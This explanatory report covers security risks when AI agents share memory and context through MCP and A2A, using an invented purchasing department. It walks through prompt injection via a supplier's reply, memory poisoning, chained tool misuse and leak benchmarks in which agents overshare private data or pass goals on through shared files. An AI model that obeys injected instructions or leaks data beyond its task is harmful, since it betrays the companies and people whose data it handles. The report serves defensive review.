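# Security risks when AI agents exchange memory and context with other tools and agents

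## What AI agents pass to tools and to one another

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps and can call tools, which are programs or data sources such as a search engine, a calendar or a company's order database. Ordinary software around the model sends it some text, and the model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. An agent looking for the cheapest supplier of a valve may repeat this process thirty times before it answers.

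Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and some exchange information with other agents, including strangers' agents. Agents can send private data in their requests and receive false statements or hidden instructions in the replies. False statements or hidden instructions can also remain in the notes until an agent acts on them weeks later. Anyone reviewing such a connection has to know what information crosses it, most of which never appears on a user's screen.

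### Context and memory

The context is the text a model reads to produce its next step. It usually holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

Memory is information that the software stores outside the model and puts back into the context in a later step or session. The store can be a database table, a folder of text files or a search index. A stored entry affects the model only after the software copies it into the context, where the model processes it like any other text. Memory is shared when more than one agent or user can read or write the store.

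### The example: a purchasing department

An invented manufacturer with 600 employees serves as the example from here on. The company, its supplier and all the numbers are inventions. It runs three agents:

| Agent | Users | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 40 buyers | Shared memory; an order database with 25,000 orders from 300 suppliers | Shared memory; draft orders, which a buyer must approve |
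| Contracts agent | 6 contract managers | Shared memory; signed contracts, including negotiated prices | Shared memory |
| Invoice agent | 9 accounts clerks | Shared memory; invoices and suppliers' bank details | Shared memory; payments of up to €2,000 without approval |

The shared memory holds about 4,000 entries, and all three agents can read and write any entry. The invoice agent can see what buyers say about contract talks because a single store was the quickest thing to build, not because anyone decided it should have that access. The purchasing agent reaches the order database through a read-only tool. For delivery dates, it asks an outside agent that a supplier, Halden Valves, owns and runs on its own servers.

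Suppose a buyer tells the purchasing agent that Halden has agreed to an 8% discount until March and does not want its other customers to hear about it. At the end of the conversation, the software prompts the model to pick out what is worth keeping, and stores the model's one-sentence reply, "Halden gives 8% off until March". Three weeks later, an accounts clerk asks the invoice agent why a Halden invoice is below the list price. The software searches the store for entries about Halden and copies the sentence into the invoice agent's context, so the agent can give the clerk a correct and useful answer.

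When the model wrote its one sentence, it left out the request for secrecy and the provenance, meaning the record of who or what supplied the information and when. The invoice agent therefore cannot tell a buyer's passing remark from a clause in a signed contract.

Engineers accepted a similar loss in the system described in Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026). A coordinating agent summarises the conversation after every ten turns and sends specialist agents the summary instead of the raw history. They write that each round of summarising can drop important details or introduce inaccuracies, but they chose it because a history that grows without limit also makes a model's answers worse.

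### What travels, and what the user sees

The same article includes a sample message from a system in which the user has typed "tell me more about option 4". The coordinating agent sends the specialist agent that sentence, four earlier turns of the conversation, and the user's location, language, postal code and previous search results. A user of such a system would normally see only the question and the answer.

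| What passes | In the purchasing example | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The question to Halden's agent about a delivery | Their own messages, yes; messages between agents, usually not |
| Conversation history | The buyer's earlier turns, attached to that question | They saw the turns, but not that the agent sent them on |
| Summaries | A paragraph that stands in for a long conversation | Rarely |
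| Tool arguments (the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool) and results | An order number going out, an order record coming back | Sometimes, behind a "show details" link |
| Files | A delivery schedule as a PDF | Usually, if the file is the finished output |
| Stored memories | The sentence about the 8% discount | Rarely at the moment of use; some products list them on a settings page |
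| Credentials | The key that admits the purchasing agent to the order database | No |

Credentials are a special case because the model doesn't need to see them either. The surrounding software can attach them to a request separately from the text.

Interoperable Context, a joint letter that lists OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and NVIDIA as collaborators, calls for common formats so that different agents can use the same knowledge bases, instructions and documents. It makes an exception for conversation histories and memories, which users may reasonably expect to stay private within one agent or platform. That exception would be hard to apply in the purchasing department, because the shared memory there is a knowledge base made from conversations.

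### How an agent uses a tool through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In the announcement of its 28 July release, the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) names the participants. The host is the AI application. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it can run on the same machine or across the internet. For each server the host creates a client, a component that looks after that one connection. In use, the steps are these:

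1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns a name, a description and the expected inputs for each.
2. The host combines the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments.
4. The host sends the call to the right server and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation.

When a buyer asks about order 4471, the purchasing agent calls the database tool with that number, and the tool returns the order record, which enters the model's context alongside the buyer's message. The model has then read two pieces of text from the server's operator, the tool's description and its result.

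The design principles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Architecture* (2026) state that a server should receive only the context it needs. It should not be able to see into other servers or read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This limits what a server can fetch for itself much more than it limits what the model sends. If a database tool has a free-text field for the reason for a query, the model may fill it with a sentence from the conversation, and the call is still valid. MCP leaves context management to the application, so whoever builds or configures the host has to add any check on that field.

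A server can also reply to a call by requesting a missing parameter or a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. A reviewer who reads only the tool's list of inputs therefore won't see everything the tool may collect.

### How one agent delegates to another through A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets independent agents find each other and delegate tasks. A client agent sends a task over a network to a remote agent. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025, version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it.

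Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, found that many developer frameworks support A2A but that usage remains low. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Someone reviewing connections today will probably find far more MCP servers than A2A agents.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter of the cloud data company Eon says her team distinguishes the two protocols by asking who decides what the answer means. An MCP server returns rows and leaves the caller to interpret them, while a remote agent decides which data to consult and what a term such as "active customer" covers. For example, the purchasing agent's company knows what "shipped" means in its own order database, but when Halden's agent reports that an order has shipped, Halden has decided what counts as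 shipped.

This example follows one delegation from start to finish, using the terms of the A2A specification. A buyer wants to know when order 4471 will arrive.

1. **Agent card.** The purchasing agent's software fetches Halden's agent card, a file in which an A2A agent states its name, skills, address and login requirements. Halden wrote the card. At Eon, the software turns the card's text into a tool description, so a remote agent's account of itself influences when the calling agent picks it.
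2. **Message.** The purchasing agent sends a message asking for the delivery date. A message consists of parts, which can be text, files or structured data, and the history or user profile described above would travel as extra parts.
3. **Task.** Halden's agent can answer a simple question directly. Otherwise it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state such as "working".
4. **Request for more input.** The order covers two factories. Halden's agent changes the task's state to "input required" and asks which factory the buyer means. The purchasing agent replies under the same task identifier. It may put the question to the buyer first, or it may answer from what is already in its context, in which case the buyer never learns that anyone asked.
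5. **Artifact.** Halden's agent returns the delivery schedule as an artifact, the protocol's term for the finished output, and marks the task as completed.

The remote agent decides which messages it keeps in the task's history. A company that wants a complete record of an exchange therefore has to keep its own.

Halden's first reply also carried a contextId, an identifier that groups related tasks and messages. If the buyer asks about another order the next day, the purchasing agent can send the same contextId, and Halden's agent can treat the new task as part of the same conversation. Halden's agent can therefore link questions that the buyer may think of as separate. The specification lets a remote agent use the contextId to keep conversation history and other internal state between tasks. The agent may delete them after a time, and should document its policy if it does.

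Eon's team also used the contextId to carry the user's identity, because A2A has no dedicated field for it. The remote agent could then answer according to that user's permissions. Schifter points out that this works because Eon owns both agents. Doing the same with Halden would give a supplier an employee's name with every question.

A2A does not require agents to expose their internal reasoning, plans or tools. Halden's agent might look up a shipping table or pass the question to a haulage firm's agent, and the purchasing agent would see the same task states and the same artifact either way. This protects trade secrets on both sides, but it also means that a reviewer can examine only the card and the traffic, not the process that produced them. The encryption and login checks that A2A requires protect the link but do not make that process visible.

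### Calling an agent and handing over to it

Microsoft's *Connect to an A2A agent endpoint from Foundry Agent Service (preview)* distinguishes two ways for one agent to bring in another on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. If Agent A calls Agent B through Foundry's A2A tool, B's answer goes back to A, which summarises it for the user and handles the user's later messages. If A passes the conversation to B through a workflow, B takes full responsibility for answering and receives all further input from the user, and A is no longer involved.

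When the purchasing agent calls Halden's agent, it chooses what to disclose in each question. The buyer reads the purchasing agent's summary and may not realise that part of it came from a supplier. The more serious risk is that Halden's text also enters the context of an agent that can read the order database and write to shared memory.

After a handover, everything the buyer types goes directly to Halden. A buyer who thinks they are still talking to the company's own assistant might well mention a rival's quote. A call is clearly the better choice for a question about delivery dates, and the example assumes one. But a call also sends data outside the company. Microsoft warns that connecting to an outside service passes on some of the customer's data, such as prompt content, and that it has not tested the outside agents that customers connect.

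### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction. It is possible because the developer's rules, the user's request and a tool's result all reach the model as text in one context. Training makes a model likely to treat the tool's result only as information, but does not guarantee it. Suppose Halden's delivery schedule contains a line telling the reader to include current contract prices in the next enquiry. If the purchasing agent complies, it sends the prices out in an ordinary, correctly formed message. This can happen even if Halden is honest, because an intruder could have altered its records or its agent could have copied the line from someone else's document. If the purchasing agent saves the line to shared memory, the instruction can resurface in later sessions and reach the other two agents, which is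 a form of memory poisoning.

A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between parties that do not control each other. The boundary between the company and Halden is obvious, but others are easier to miss because they do not match the divisions on the network diagram. The order database sits on the company's own servers, yet if suppliers type the delivery notes in it, reading a note brings a supplier's text into the agent's context. The three agents have one owner, but the buyers do not control what the accounts clerks' agent does with an entry the buyers caused. Microsoft's engineers recommend a shared store for trusted internal agents that already have access to the storage. For agents in different organisations, they prefer to put selected context into each message, so that the sender controls what the receiver gets. The purchasing department follows that advice with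 Halden, which has no access to the store. Nobody in the department has asked whether its own three agents trust one another enough to share all 4,000 entries.

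## Rating how sensitive a shared memory is

The sensitivity of a shared memory depends on what its entries contain, who can read and write them, and what the agents that read them can do. For example, the entry "Halden gives 8% off until March" poses little risk in one buyer's notebook, but more in the purchasing department's shared memory, where 55 employees and three agents can access it and one of those agents can make payments.

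### Why the same note becomes more sensitive

Sharing a note gives it more readers, including some its author didn't anticipate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, a 2026 paper, describes a research group whose agent keeps preferred methods in a common "playbook". One scientist's settings for crystallography experiments can hint at unpublished work, and the agent may include them when a colleague asks what the group is doing. The colleague is allowed to use the agent, but the agent saves whatever helps with later tasks and has no way to separate what is safe to share from what is private to one person.

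Entries in a shared memory become less reliable as more writers add to it. A buyer who rereads their own note can remember the conversation behind it, but a clerk who gets it from the invoice agent cannot. Agents usually don't check the entries they read. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), bad entries can spread through a shared store faster than each agent's own safety checks can contain them, because every agent trusts the store.

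Notes also stay in memory after the facts in them stop being true. The Halden discount ends in March, but the sentence about it stays until someone deletes it, and by then another agent may have repeated it in a summary. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that storing memory creates a duty to delete or revoke what an agent has written, a duty that none of the controls they surveyed meets.

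Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose a buyer notes that the company needs 12,000 valves by June, and a contract manager notes that the contract with Halden's main rival ends in May. Anyone at Halden who saw both notes would know that the company must soon buy in bulk and has lost its alternative supplier. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, a disclosure that results only from combining two or more answers that each comply with policy. They rank it as one of the two least protected risks in the field. Separate stores would have kept the buyer's note and the contract manager's note apart.

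A note also loses the setting in which someone gave the information. The summary dropped the buyer's request for secrecy, but even a full transcript would leave out that the buyer was talking to a purchasing assistant during a negotiation and probably expected only other buyers to benefit. Privacy researchers use the term contextual integrity for the idea that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the people involved and the norms of the setting.

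Finally, a note can affect agents with different permissions. If the purchasing agent reads in a supplier's message that Halden bills transport separately and saves this as a fact, the invoice agent may treat it as a reason to pay a transport bill. The supplier has then influenced a payment system that neither it nor the purchasing agent can use. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) list this route from low-privilege to high-privilege agents in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a catalogue of threats. They compiled it with the help of generative AI and an expert reviewer, so it is evidence that the route is plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

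### Data to protect and a control on behaviour

Microsoft advises companies to treat agent memory as "both high-value data and a control plane", the part of a system that determines how the rest behaves. In a 2026 statement, it set a separate requirement for each role.

A company needs to protect agent memory as it protects customer records. In Microsoft 365, memories fall under the same policies as mailbox data, including encryption, separation between tenants and procedures for handling people's requests about their own data. A company that builds its own memory store needs equivalent policies. It has to know who may read each entry and for how long, and be able to find and delete entries.

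Memory needs controls as strict as those on any system that can act, because a stored entry can change which tools an agent picks or what it refuses to do, sometimes in another application and long after the original conversation. The company has to know who can write entries and where each one came from, and it must be able to undo a bad one. Human approval is harder to arrange for memories than for payments because software usually writes memories when the user isn't watching.

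An entry can score very differently on confidentiality and control role. The Halden discount is confidential but has little effect on what an agent does. The entry "Halden's invoices don't need a matching delivery record" contains no secret, but an invoice agent that acts on it could pay for valves that never arrived. An ordinary classification scheme would label that entry harmless. Companies are probably more likely to overlook the control role, since they have long sorted documents by confidentiality and have had little reason to sort them by their effect on software.

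### Contamination with no attacker

Honest users can spoil one another's results, which *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls unintentional cross-user contamination. One user gives an agent information that is right for their own task, and the agent stores it and later applies it to another user's task, where it is wrong. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers 2. A later user asks about last year without the explanation and also gets 2, although the right answer for the calendar year is 0.

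The team wrote 34 such conventions by hand and tested them on two systems running OpenAI's GPT-4o. One system answers questions about clinical databases and reuses past questions and solutions from a shared memory. The other works in a simulated Slack workspace, where the agent can see all users' earlier conversations. For each convention, the team chose up to three related tasks that the agent got right without it, then ran each task three times with the convention in the store and three times without it.

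| Where the convention was stored | Tasks it changed | After a model cleaned entries before storage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical dataset MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Clinical dataset eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that when a task clashes with a stored convention, the agent usually applies the convention anyway. They don't measure how often an ordinary office would run into the problem, because the researchers picked tasks that were likely to clash. On eICU almost all the failures were confident wrong answers rather than error messages, so a user would have had no reason to check.

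Cleaning worked well in Slack, where the conventions existed only as text. In the clinical system, the stored solutions included program code, and a rounding rule or date filter often remained in the code after the cleaning model had removed it from the description. A store that holds queries, scripts or spreadsheet formulas therefore calls for more caution than one that holds only sentences.

A buyer in the purchasing department might ask the agent to leave transport costs out of price comparisons because the company collects the goods itself. If the agent saves this as a general method, a contract manager could later choose the wrong supplier because the comparison omits transport costs.

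The difficulty remains with models newer than GPT-4o. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v4-flash, in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system shares descriptions of how to do a task but keeps each user's preferences separate. On a test of delivery, travel and other personal services, this approach raised average success by about 1.8 percentage points compared with keeping each user's memories entirely separate.

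The researchers also let agents retrieve other users' preferences, labeled with their source and marked as hints. For all four models, average success was lower than when agents shared only procedures, though Gemini's fell by only 0.2 points. On a coding test, Gemini and Gemma did worse with everyone's preferences than with only the current user's preferences and no shared experience. Labeling a preference with its source does not reliably stop a model from misapplying it. But keeping every memory separate also has a drawback, and the best memories to share are procedures that suit everyone.

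### Three conditions that sharing can join

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three things an agent must have for an attacker to steal data through it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the private data and send it out.

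People often create the combination without noticing, because MCP encourages them to connect tools from different sources. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case that the security company Snyk reported. An agent had one server for fetching web pages and another for converting files to a simpler text format. Hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to read a local file with the second server and send the contents out through a tool with network access. Each call was valid on its own, so the theft could be detected only by looking at the whole sequence.

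A shared memory can do the same across agents. In a more careful version of the purchasing department, the purchasing agent has no order database and only asks Halden about deliveries. It reads text from an outsider and can send messages out, but it has no private data worth stealing. The contracts agent knows every negotiated price, but it reads no text from outsiders and sends nothing outside the company. Neither agent meets all three conditions.

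Suppose the two agents now share a memory store. The contracts agent saves what a rival of Halden's charges for valves. When a buyer asks about a Halden delivery, the software retrieves the rival's price along with other entries about valves. If Halden's next reply contains an instruction to include competing prices, the purchasing agent has what it needs to comply. Someone reviewing the two agents separately would have approved both. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that two coding agents can leak data through a shared workspace even though each agent's steps look harmless.

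The department's real purchasing agent reads Halden's replies, can look up what the company pays 300 suppliers, and sends messages to Halden, so it met all three conditions before anyone shared a memory. Sharing added the contract managers' notes to the information the agent could leak.

### Meta's Rule of Two and the objections to it

Willison's list covers only the theft of data, while an attacker may prefer to have an agent make a payment or delete a file. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

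- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or an order.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session should act only with a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from Willison's list and from a rule for the Chromium browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, recounts that since 2019 the rule has allowed programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

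Meta's example is an agent that handles someone's e-mail. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, run it without private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. The purchasing department's invoice agent breaks the rule because it reads suppliers' invoices, has their bank details and can pay small bills on its own. Willison's list might not have covered that agent, because a payment isn't primarily a way to send data out.

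In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe". He argued that this pair can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private data property also covers access to sensitive systems, so an agent without it may change things freely only where the result doesn't matter, such as in a closed test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but developers still have to decide which systems are sensitive.

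The properties can also be hard to separate in practice. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on the security blog mbgsec, questions how an e-mail agent can tell untrusted spam from private messages in the same inbox. The order database has the same problem if one record holds both the price the company paid and a supplier's delivery note.

The words "within one session" cause the most trouble for shared memory. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a supplier's message on Monday and saves a note about it. On Tuesday the invoice agent starts a new session, reads no invoices and uses its access to payments. It seems to have only two of the three properties, but the supplier's text may have reached it through Monday's note. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a promotion, in which content that should carry an untrusted label becomes part of the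 agent's trusted internal state without a person deciding that it should. mbgsec also questioned whether "change state" includes an agent's own stored notes, and guessed that Meta meant only outside actions, but considered the wider reading crucial for agents that keep notes.

One fix is to treat a note as untrusted if the agent had untrusted text in its context when it wrote the note. If applied strictly, this rule would exclude most of what an agent remembers. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference, a private e-mail and an excerpt from a web page. If the session is given the most restrictive labels of anything in it, all of it becomes both untrusted and secret, although no single item is both. The proposed system labels each item separately instead. This is better, but it requires tracking where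 each sentence came from, which is difficult once a model has condensed several sources into one.

Meta warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. The rule therefore doesn't cover accidental contamination between users. Willison still considers it the best practical advice available, because he doesn't trust filters that claim to detect malicious text. He cites a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

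### A rating procedure

The following steps apply the three conditions to a whole store rather than to one agent's session.

1. **List the stores.** Include places that nobody calls memory, such as shared folders and common accounts. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that in one widely used test environment, agents with separate browser sessions still share the accounts and databases of the websites they visit. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers switched off the memory function and some agents passed their goals to later agents through shared files.
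2. **List the readers, writers and outgoing connections of each store.** Count both agents and people. Include outsiders whose text an agent reads before it writes an entry, since they can influence what it saves. For every agent that reads the store, write down where it can send data and what it can do without approval.
3. **Sort the contents.** Microsoft's guidance says to keep credentials, payment data, government identity numbers and known malicious patterns out of memory altogether. An agent should never infer sensitive attributes such as health, race, religion or politics, and may store them only if the user states them explicitly. Preferences, tasks and other general data can go in with standard safeguards, for the purposes of the service.
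4. **Rate the store by its most exposed path.** A path runs from someone who can get text into the store, through an agent that reads it, to a message or action. The rating is high if a path joins outsiders' text, something worth protecting, and a way to send data out or act without approval. It is medium if no path is complete but the store holds confidential information, or if people rely on the agents' answers without checking them. Otherwise it is low.

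A store's rating should be based on its most exposed path, because an attacker needs only one. In an average, 50 harmless readers could outweigh the one that can make payments. The rating should only determine how thoroughly to review the store. An agent's read access is a separate decision, best made entry by entry for the reason AgentKernel gives.

Microsoft's categories need an addition for business use. Under them, the Halden discount would count as general data, although the supplier asked the buyer to keep it secret. The department should mark negotiated prices and similar terms as confidential. It should also delete any supplier bank details the invoice agent has saved, and have the agent look them up in the accounts system each time, so that a false memory can't redirect a payment. If the purchasing agent notices that a buyer is away every Thursday, it must not store a guess about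 the buyer's health.

### The department before and after sharing

Suppose each agent originally kept its own store. The count assumes that no employee uses more than one of the agents, that suppliers type the delivery notes in the order database, and that invoices arrive at an email address anyone can write to. Administrators with direct access to the stores would raise the count in every row.

| Store | Agents that can read or change a note | Employees who can do so through an agent | Outsiders' text that can influence it | Ways out | Rating |
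|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent's own | 1 | 40 | Halden's replies; suppliers' delivery notes | Messages to Halden | High |
| Contracts agent's own | 1 | 6 | Only contracts the company has reviewed and signed | None | Medium |
| Invoice agent's own | 1 | 9 | Invoices from anyone | Payments of up to €2,000 | High |
| One store for all three | 3 | 55 | All of the above | All of the above | High |

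Sharing the note about the Halden discount raises the number of employees who can read or change it from 40 to 55, and the number of agents from one to three. The 15 extra people are mostly a minor concern. It matters more that a stranger's invoice can now influence what the store contains about Halden, and that the note can affect an agent that pays bills.

The contract managers' notes are affected most. Six people and one agent could access them before, and now 55 people and three agents can, so their rating rises from medium to high although their text hasn't changed. *Always-On Agents* proposes a rule that would have prevented this: writing to a shared store may keep or narrow the range of people and agents an entry is meant for, but must never silently widen it. Every entry the department's contracts agent saves breaks that rule.

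Giving the contracts agent its own store again would be the least disruptive improvement. Buyers would lose quick answers about contract terms and would have to ask one of the six managers. The purchasing agent's store would still rate high because that agent would keep reading suppliers' text, looking up confidential prices and sending messages to Halden.

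## Deciding what an agent may send out

Even with its own memory store, the purchasing agent would still send messages to Halden, and those messages can reveal private information without any attack. The agent has permission to read the information and to contact Halden, but the department has no rule about which information it may send to Halden for which task.

### How private data leaves without theft

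Suppose a buyer compares Halden's prices with a rival's and then asks when order 4471 will arrive. If the software attaches the recent conversation to the question, Halden also receives the comparison.

An agent can also reveal private details in a tool's free-text field. If it writes "urgent, production stops on 3 June" in the comments field of a haulage firm's price calculator, the firm can guess that the company would pay a high price. The agent may also answer a question too fully. When Halden's agent asks which of two factories the buyer means, the purchasing agent may name it and add that the factory has almost run out of valves.

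The person using an agent will rarely notice when it sends too much information to another agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to a second agent.

### Contextual integrity as a test

Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, whether information should be shared depends on the setting in which someone gave it as well as on its secrecy. A patient who describes an illness to a doctor expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises the conditions as social role, purpose and governing norms. Lahjouji and Colaco add that the theory helps to judge whether an agent should share something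 it is technically permitted to share.

A reviewer can turn this into five questions to ask about any piece of information in a message. Nissenbaum wrote about privacy, but the questions also apply to business secrets.

| Question | Order number | A rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends it? | The purchasing agent, for a buyer | The purchasing agent, for a buyer |
| Who receives it? | Halden's agent | Halden's agent |
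| Who or what is it about? | An order that Halden is filling | Another supplier's offer |
| What type of information is it? | A reference both companies use | A negotiated price |
| What is the purpose? | To find out when the order will arrive | To find out when the order will arrive |
| Result | Send | Withhold |

The rival gave its price to win the company's business and would not expect a competitor to see it. Halden also doesn't need the price to look up a date. The agent could send the same price to the contracts agent to prepare for a negotiation.

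The purpose should be a specific task, such as "find the delivery date of order 4471", because a purpose like "help the supplier serve us better" would justify sending almost anything. Once a summary has dropped the source of a piece of information, the agent often can't tell in what setting someone gave it. If the agent can't tell, it should withhold the information or ask the buyer.

### What an audit of final answers misses

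AgentLeak measures how often agents break a rule of this kind. It has 1,000 invented scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each contains a task, a set of private fields, and a list of the fields the task requires. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task requires 3. Two specialists rated every field, and the list includes only those both considered probably or definitely necessary.

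The team ran every scenario on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinating agent that delegated to a worker. Half of the scenarios included an attack. After discarding 21 runs that timed out or left incomplete records, they had 4,979 pairs of runs.

AgentLeak covers seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, inputs to tools, outputs from tools, shared memory, system logs and saved files. The main results cover final answers, messages and shared memory. A channel counted as leaking in a run if at least one unneeded private field appeared there. Software searched for unique markers planted in the data and for recognisable formats such as card numbers, and a small language model looked for paraphrases. On 1,000 test passages, the language model flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones and missed 7.4% of the leaks. Searching for markers and formats alone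 would have caught only 18% of the leaks, so a filter that looks for card numbers is a poor safeguard. A specialist checked 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94.

| Model | Leak in the final answer | Leak in messages between agents | Clean final answer, leak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
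| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All models | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

Shared memory leaked in 46.7% of runs, and in each of those runs a message or final answer leaked too. A single agent leaked in 43.2% of its final answers. Adding a second agent made leaks in the final answer less common but raised the share of runs with any leak to 68.9%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues write that an audit of final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those without a leak. Such an audit would have passed about 60% of the runs that did leak. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs in scenarios without an attack, about the same as in scenarios with one. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents also passed unneeded private data to tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

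In a separate set of scenarios, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left the internal leak rate at 31%. A company that installed such a filter and audited only final answers would see few leaks and miss those in other channels. Even a reviewer who reads every channel cannot rule out leaks just because the messages look ordinary.

The exact rates are less reliable than the finding that a gap exists. The people and records are synthetic, all the text is in English, and the multi-agent runs use only two agents in one arrangement. The scenarios also give agents far more private data than they need, so the results can't be used to estimate how often leaks would happen in a real office. In a test of four developer frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The paper attributes these lower rates to the absence of attacks, but its main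 results show almost the same rates with and without attacks, so the choice of scenarios is a likelier explanation. In the set used to test the filter, final answers even leaked more often than the internal channels.

A leak in AgentLeak often means that one agent told a colleague's agent more than the task required. That information may never reach an outsider, so a leak is also not necessarily a breach. In the purchasing department, an unnecessary price in a message to the contracts agent would be this kind of leak, while the same price in a message to Halden would be a disclosure to another company.

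### Outside agents and new settings

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested an assistant that had access to a user's emails, calendar, finances and medical history while it planned a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package with an outside service provider's agent. The provider's agent was hostile and gave a plausible business reason for each of its 611 requests for private details.

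In travel planning, GPT-5 gave away the requested detail in 89% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 56%. GPT-5 completed 97% of the required parts of the plan and Claude Sonnet 4 95%, so most of GPT-5's extra disclosure gained the user very little. Across the models, better planners often leaked more, but this comparison suggests that a model can plan well while leaking less.

The test also varied how closely the private details related to the task. In insurance and property planning, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 58% to 72% of unrelated details and 78% to 83% of related details that the provider didn't need. It leaked 91% to 94% of details that the provider needed only in a less specific form. For example, a home buyer's assistant can say that the buyer needs room for visiting family without saying that "Lisa's parents visit monthly from Vancouver". A rule that only allows or blocks each type of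 information would miss this problem, so a rule also has to set the level of detail.

Every provider in ConVerse was hostile, so its rates are weak evidence about conversations with honest providers. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models without an attacker. The researchers gave models the memories of ten invented people, averaging 147 facts each, and asked them to write messages to recipients such as landlords, employers and doctors. GPT-5, playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, labelled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out. The researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed.

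One of the resulting messages disclosed a suspended nursing licence to a landlord, and another gave a company's benefits office the case number of a divorce. Models often picked the right general subject but not the right details. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts and 14% of those it should have withheld.

| Model | Unsuitable facts revealed at least once | Necessary facts included |
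|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column shows the worst case over about 46 tasks with five attempts at each, not the share of messages that contained a leak. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. With five attempts at each task, the figure was 25.1%.

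A small risk in each message adds up over many messages because a single disclosure is enough to leak a fact. If an agent reveals a fact with probability *p* in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that mentions a confidential price in 2% of its messages has about a 64% chance of mentioning it at least once in 50 messages. A reviewer who reads five sample messages to Halden will probably find no disclosure.

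Mireshghallah and colleagues also gave GPT-5 stricter instructions to protect privacy, which reduced leaks but made the model leave out more of the necessary facts. In a test on Qwen-3 30B, letting the model reason before answering reduced leaks with almost no loss of necessary facts. The tests covered only single messages, without tools, and newer models may do better. However, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training for helpfulness can lead a model to share private memories in unsuitable settings, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

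### Facts that disclose something together

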